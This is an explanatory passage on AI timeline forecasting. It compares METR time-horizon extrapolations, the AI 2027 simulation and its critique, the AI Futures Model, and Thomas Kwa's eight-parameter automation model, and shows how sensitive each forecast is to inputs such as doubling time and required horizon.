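| 89 days (since 2024) | 338 days (January 2027) | 657 days (November 2027) |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 498 days (June 2027) | 967 days (September 2028) |
| 207 days (2019–2025) | 786 days (April 2028) | 1,528 days (April 2030) |

The choice of doubling time moves the one-month date by 448 days and the one-year date by 871 days. An error in the starting horizon moves both dates equally. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, starting from the lower limit would delay both dates by about five months, and starting from the upper limit would bring them forward by almost eleven months.

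The projected date when AI reaches a one-month time horizon varies by about nine months across METR's 95% interval for the long-run doubling time (166 to 240 days). Choosing a different fitting period moves that date by up to 15 months.

The type of task can matter even more. Redwood Research estimates that for software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify, horizons are about 20 times longer than METR's, while for randomly selected tasks inside AI companies they are two or three times shorter. At 131 days per doubling, switching to the easily verified tasks would bring every date forward by about 19 months, and switching to the companies' internal tasks would delay them by four to seven months.

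### The model behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) used a simulation to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. It defined this as an AI as productive as a company whose coders all matched its best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies each. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, while their medians were somewhat later.

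*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the computational physicist and blogger titotal, describes the simulation in detail. The simpler of the simulation's two versions starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecaster Eli Lifland set the horizon that a superhuman coder would need at 10 years, while his fellow forecaster set it at 1.5 months. Each gave about a 40% probability to exponential growth and another 40% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

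The simulation then adds a few months for the coder to become cheap, and shortens the wait to allow for AI's help with research. Before those adjustments, the central values give these waiting times:

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Exponential growth | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

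The forecasters' required horizons differ by a factor of 80, which changes the forecast date by 28 months if growth is exponential but by only 8 months if it is superexponential.

### titotal's objections and the replies

The superexponential curve reaches infinity after 45 months no matter where it starts, so the starting horizon hardly affects the result. A Reddit user lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely arrival date, with a median of 2035. The change adds about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at 4.5 months each but no more than about 15 months on the superexponential curve. Titotal concedes that such a curve can be a reasonable approximation over a short period, but the forecasters needed evidence for choosing it.

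One of the forecasters' arguments for acceleration was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. Shorter delays weaken that case because they make progress look faster than it is, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument. The forecasters also argued that a system able to do one-week tasks needs few extra skills to do one-year tasks. According to the critique, this is doubtful because AI systems can learn short tasks from abundant examples and tutorials, while examples of year-long projects are rare. Neither side had measurements to settle the question.

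The simulation also used fixed values for the starting horizon and the 10% reduction, although the reduction is one of its most influential inputs. Lifland gave the reduction a range of values in a revised version in June 2025.

Another objection concerned the simulation's formula for how much AI speeds up research, which implied that AI progress had sped up by about two-thirds since 2022. One of the forecasters had separately estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. The formula also applied to the exponential option, so growth accelerated there too. Lifland's revision added research staff and accumulated research to the calculation, but without checking it against past data.

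The presentation of the forecast had two further problems. The forecasters had shared a chart of accelerating time horizons that didn't come from the simulation, and Lifland agreed that it was unrepresentative after comparing it with simulated runs. They had also described their preferred version of the model as starting with a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the code ignored that curve and used dates they had entered themselves. Lifland said the curve had informed those dates and promised to correct the description.

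Lifland still disagreed with titotal about method. His revision made his estimates about two years later, with a median of 2030 in the preferred version. He also raised his probability of eventual superexponential growth to about 90%, which titotal considers poorly justified.

To show how little the data restrict the forecast, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit METR's results. Some reach the 1.5-month horizon between mid-2026 and 2031, and at least one never reaches it.

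### Why the next model gave a later date

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the simulation with the *AI Futures Model*. The new model forecasts when the automated coder will arrive, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human coders than stop using AI for coding.

The forecaster first chooses the time horizon an automated coder would need. The model uses METR's trend to convert this into an amount of effective compute, then projects when a leading company will reach that amount. The projection accounts for compute, human researchers and AI assistance. Better AI speeds up research, but further improvements become harder to find. A Monte Carlo simulation accounts for uncertainty in the inputs.

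The project ran both the old and new models with Lifland's central estimates and superexponential growth. The superhuman coder's arrival date moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Less benefit from AI assistance before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
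| Research also needs compute for experiments | 1 year |

Slower-than-expected growth in measured 80% horizons accounts for only 0.6 years of the delay. Most of the rest comes from changes to the model and its projected inputs. The old model left out diminishing returns to software research, and a bug made it overstate the help from AI systems that precede the superhuman coder. These findings support titotal's criticism of the formula for AI's help. But the project kept superexponential growth. Without it, the forecast would have changed less, because the exponential version of the old model had predicted September 2028.

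### How one parameter can move the date by two decades

The new model has a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor, *g*. Each doubling of the time horizon requires *g* times as many doublings of effective compute as the one before it. Successive doublings of the horizon are equally hard when *g* is 1 and get easier when *g* is below 1.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* reports that this parameter alone could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, with a value of 1 giving the later date. Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's director, got a much smaller effect when he replaced superexponential growth with exponential growth in his own version. His date moved to 2034, five years later than before, or to 2030 with a faster doubling time of about four months.

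The required horizon explains part of the difference between 2034 and 2049. Kokotajlo thought an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of 3 years, while Lifland's median was 125 years. A horizon of half an hour, which is close to the best measurements in late 2025, would have to double 13.6 times to reach 3 years and 18.9 times to reach 125 years.

At four months per doubling, Kokotajlo's 13.6 doublings end in mid-2030, which matches his result. At his original 5.5 months, they end in early 2032, two years before the model's date. The model gives a later date because it also projects slower growth in compute and staff. The AI Futures Project explains that this growth slows further the longer a projection runs, which delays late forecasts even more.

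METR's 2049 figure probably uses Lifland's settings. At 5.5 months each, the five additional doublings would take only about two and a quarter years, so slower growth and other differences between the two forecasters' settings would have to account for most of the 15-year gap.

The required horizon matters much less when *g* is below 1. With *g* = 0.9, reaching a 125-year horizon takes 8.6 times as much progress in effective compute, measured in doublings, as the first doubling of the horizon, and reaching a 3-year horizon takes 7.6 times as much. With *g* = 1, the figures are 18.9 and 13.6, respectively.

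### A model with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher who reported the range from 2028 to 2049, thought time horizons were too poorly defined to settle the value of *g*. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026 he published a simplified version with eight, which leaves out time horizons and estimates how much AI research has been automated:

yearly change in *S* = [*L* / (1 − *f*)]^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1−β)

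*f* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*v* × [ln(*C* × *S*) − ln *E*]))

Here *S* is the efficiency of AI software, *C* is compute, *L* is human labor and *f* is the automated share of research tasks. *E* is the effective compute at which AI automates half the tasks. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so automating half the tasks doubles the labor available for each remaining task, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The exponents α and ζ describe how much labor and compute help, β describes how quickly improvements get harder, and *v* determines how quickly automation rises with effective compute.

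Kwa assumed that AI had automated between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026, and that software efficiency was growing 5x a year. He deliberately chose conservative assumptions, with no superexponential growth in time horizons and no complete automation. The model's median date for automating 99% of AI research was still 2032.

To test sensitivity, Kwa fixed one parameter at a time and drew the others at random. Only β and *v* had large effects. Setting β to 0.9, near the top of its range of 0.3 to 1, moved the median to 2034. Moving it to 2036 by changing *v* alone required automation so slow that going from 50% to 73% automation took 37 times as much effective compute.

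By a rough calculation, the time to reach 99% automation depends much more on *v* than on the starting level of automation. The calculation assumes that effective compute keeps growing at its starting rate of about 13x a year. If automation starts at 37.5%, the middle of Kwa's range, reaching 99% takes about three years at the fastest value of *v* he considered and more than eight at the slowest. With a middle value of *v*, starting at 50% instead of 25% shortens the time by only about 14 months.

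One of the AI Futures Model's developers replied that it was implausible to be so confident of 99% automation before 2040, and doubted that measuring uplift, the speed-up that AI gives human researchers, would narrow the forecast much. Kwa agreed that he was less certain overall than his model's results implied. But he argued that automation had apparently risen from at most 20% to nearly 40% during 2025, and that such a steep rise was evidence against dates as late as 2049. The developer thought the uplift data were too limited to show this. Kwa also couldn't backtest his model on earlier years, because AI had automated so little research before 2025.

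### New data and new forecasts in 2026

In April, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to earlier dates. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had switched to METR's new task suite and added recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his median doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his required horizon from 3 years to 1 because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

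The shorter doubling time probably mattered most. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 1 hour 11 minutes is 12.3 doublings short of a 3-year horizon, so cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings the date forward by about 18 months. Lowering the required horizon from 3 years to 1 brings it forward by about six more. Kokotajlo's median moved only about 18 months in total, possibly because the superexponential growth in his model reduces the effect of both inputs.

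In August the AI Futures Project began using coding uplift as its preferred way to estimate when the automated coder would arrive. An uplift of 2x means that AI doubles the speed of software engineers, and the part that grows exponentially is uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20x:

5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

The table changes one input at a time, using other values the project discussed.

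| Changed input | Months until the automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Current uplift is 4x, as an Anthropic staff survey suggests | 13 |
| Current uplift is 1.04x, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 44 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 |
| Required uplift is 32x, as in the full model | 25 |

The endpoint matters much less here than in a forecast based on time horizons, but the starting point matters more. The project warns that employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always overestimate it by the same percentage, the doubling time changes little, but the forecast starts too high.

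The project also estimated the date from revenue. Uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat reassuring. But all three estimates use the same model and the same projections of compute and staff, so their agreement doesn't test the model or those projections. The project acknowledged that its members could have unconsciously chosen values that supported their existing views.

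In a discussion of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader pointed out that new data hadn't brought Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians closer, and a project member called this "somewhat concerning". Kokotajlo and Lifland had both revised their forecasts after each new model, but they still disagreed on the assumptions that made those forecasts differ.

Comparing actual progress with the AI 2027 scenario gives another estimate. If the scenario's automated coder arrives at the start of 2027, and actual progress since April 2025 has been 75% as fast as in the scenario, a real one would arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. Second Thoughts points out that uplift had reached only 17% of the level the scenario predicted, and a pace that slow would mean 2035. Part of this shortfall comes from the scenario's inflated starting estimate.

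The largest change came in November, after METR investigated AI research at Anthropic. METR estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025, when progress was already faster than the long-run trend.

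The AI Futures Project translated METR's estimate into a 1.7x speed-up caused by AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They also shifted their focus from the automated coder to a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, which can replace a company's entire research staff. Kokotajlo had previously given that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All the forecasters now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

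Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating employees' reports of uplift gave mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the existing model that matched the 1.7x speed-up gave a median of February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2x in May made that date later, because it ruled out some of the fastest-growing runs.

The filtered median is weaker evidence than its precise date suggests. Fewer than 400 of every 10,000 runs would pass the November filter, and all of them come from a model that had just failed a test for reasons the researchers had not worked out.

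METR's estimate is also very uncertain. At the low end of its range, the total speed-up is 1.3x, of which AI caused only about 1.24x. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026, so the low-end figure is within that range. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, partly because small changes in acceleration can move the date dramatically.

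### Changing one input or all of them

The uplift table is a one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes one input and holds the others at their central values. The method is easy to understand, but its results can depend on those central values.

In the earlier table for AI 2027, the assumption that seems to matter more depends on the baseline. If an analyst starts with exponential growth and a required horizon of 1.5 months, raising the requirement to 10 years delays the forecast by 28 months, while switching to superexponential growth brings it forward by 16, so the required horizon seems to matter more. The shape of growth seems to matter more if she starts with superexponential growth and a requirement of 10 years, because switching to exponential growth then delays the forecast by 36 months, while lowering the requirement to 1.5 months brings it forward by 8.

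A global sensitivity analysis changes all the inputs together and measures how much of the variation in the result comes from each one:

share due to an input = variance of the average result at each value of that input / total variance

If all four combinations in the table are equally likely, the average waiting time is 59 months with exponential growth and 33 with superexponential growth. It is 37 months with the lower required horizon and 55 with the higher one. The shape of growth therefore explains about 61% of the variance and the required horizon explains 29%. The remaining 9% or so comes from their interaction, because the required horizon matters more when growth is exponential.

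Kwa plotted the eight-parameter model's median against each input while drawing the other inputs at random, so the results didn't depend on one set of central values. But these plots don't show how much of the total variance each input causes or which inputs interact.

The results of a global analysis depend on the ranges the analyst chooses for the inputs. An input with a fixed value contributes nothing to the variance. The 10% reduction in doubling times was fixed in the original AI 2027 simulation, so its share of the variance would have been zero, even though changing it could move the forecast by years.

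Inputs can also be related. The AI Futures Project assumed that if AI's coding ability improves quickly, its research judgment probably will too. This affects both when the superhuman coder arrives and what happens afterward. Of all runs of the December model, 17% had a feedback loop in AI research at least as strong as the one in AI 2027, compared with 35% of the runs in which the superhuman coder arrived in 2027. Kokotajlo wasn't sure about this relationship, because a later arrival would give companies more time to accumulate compute, which could make subsequent progress faster.

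Forecasts based on time horizons depend most on the shape of growth, the current doubling time and the required horizon. Kwa's model depends most on how hard it is to improve software further and how quickly greater capability leads to automation. Neither list includes errors in a model's structure, which can't be found by varying its inputs. In December Lifland allowed for such errors by setting his median about a year and a half later than the model's, but by November he thought the model had been too slow.
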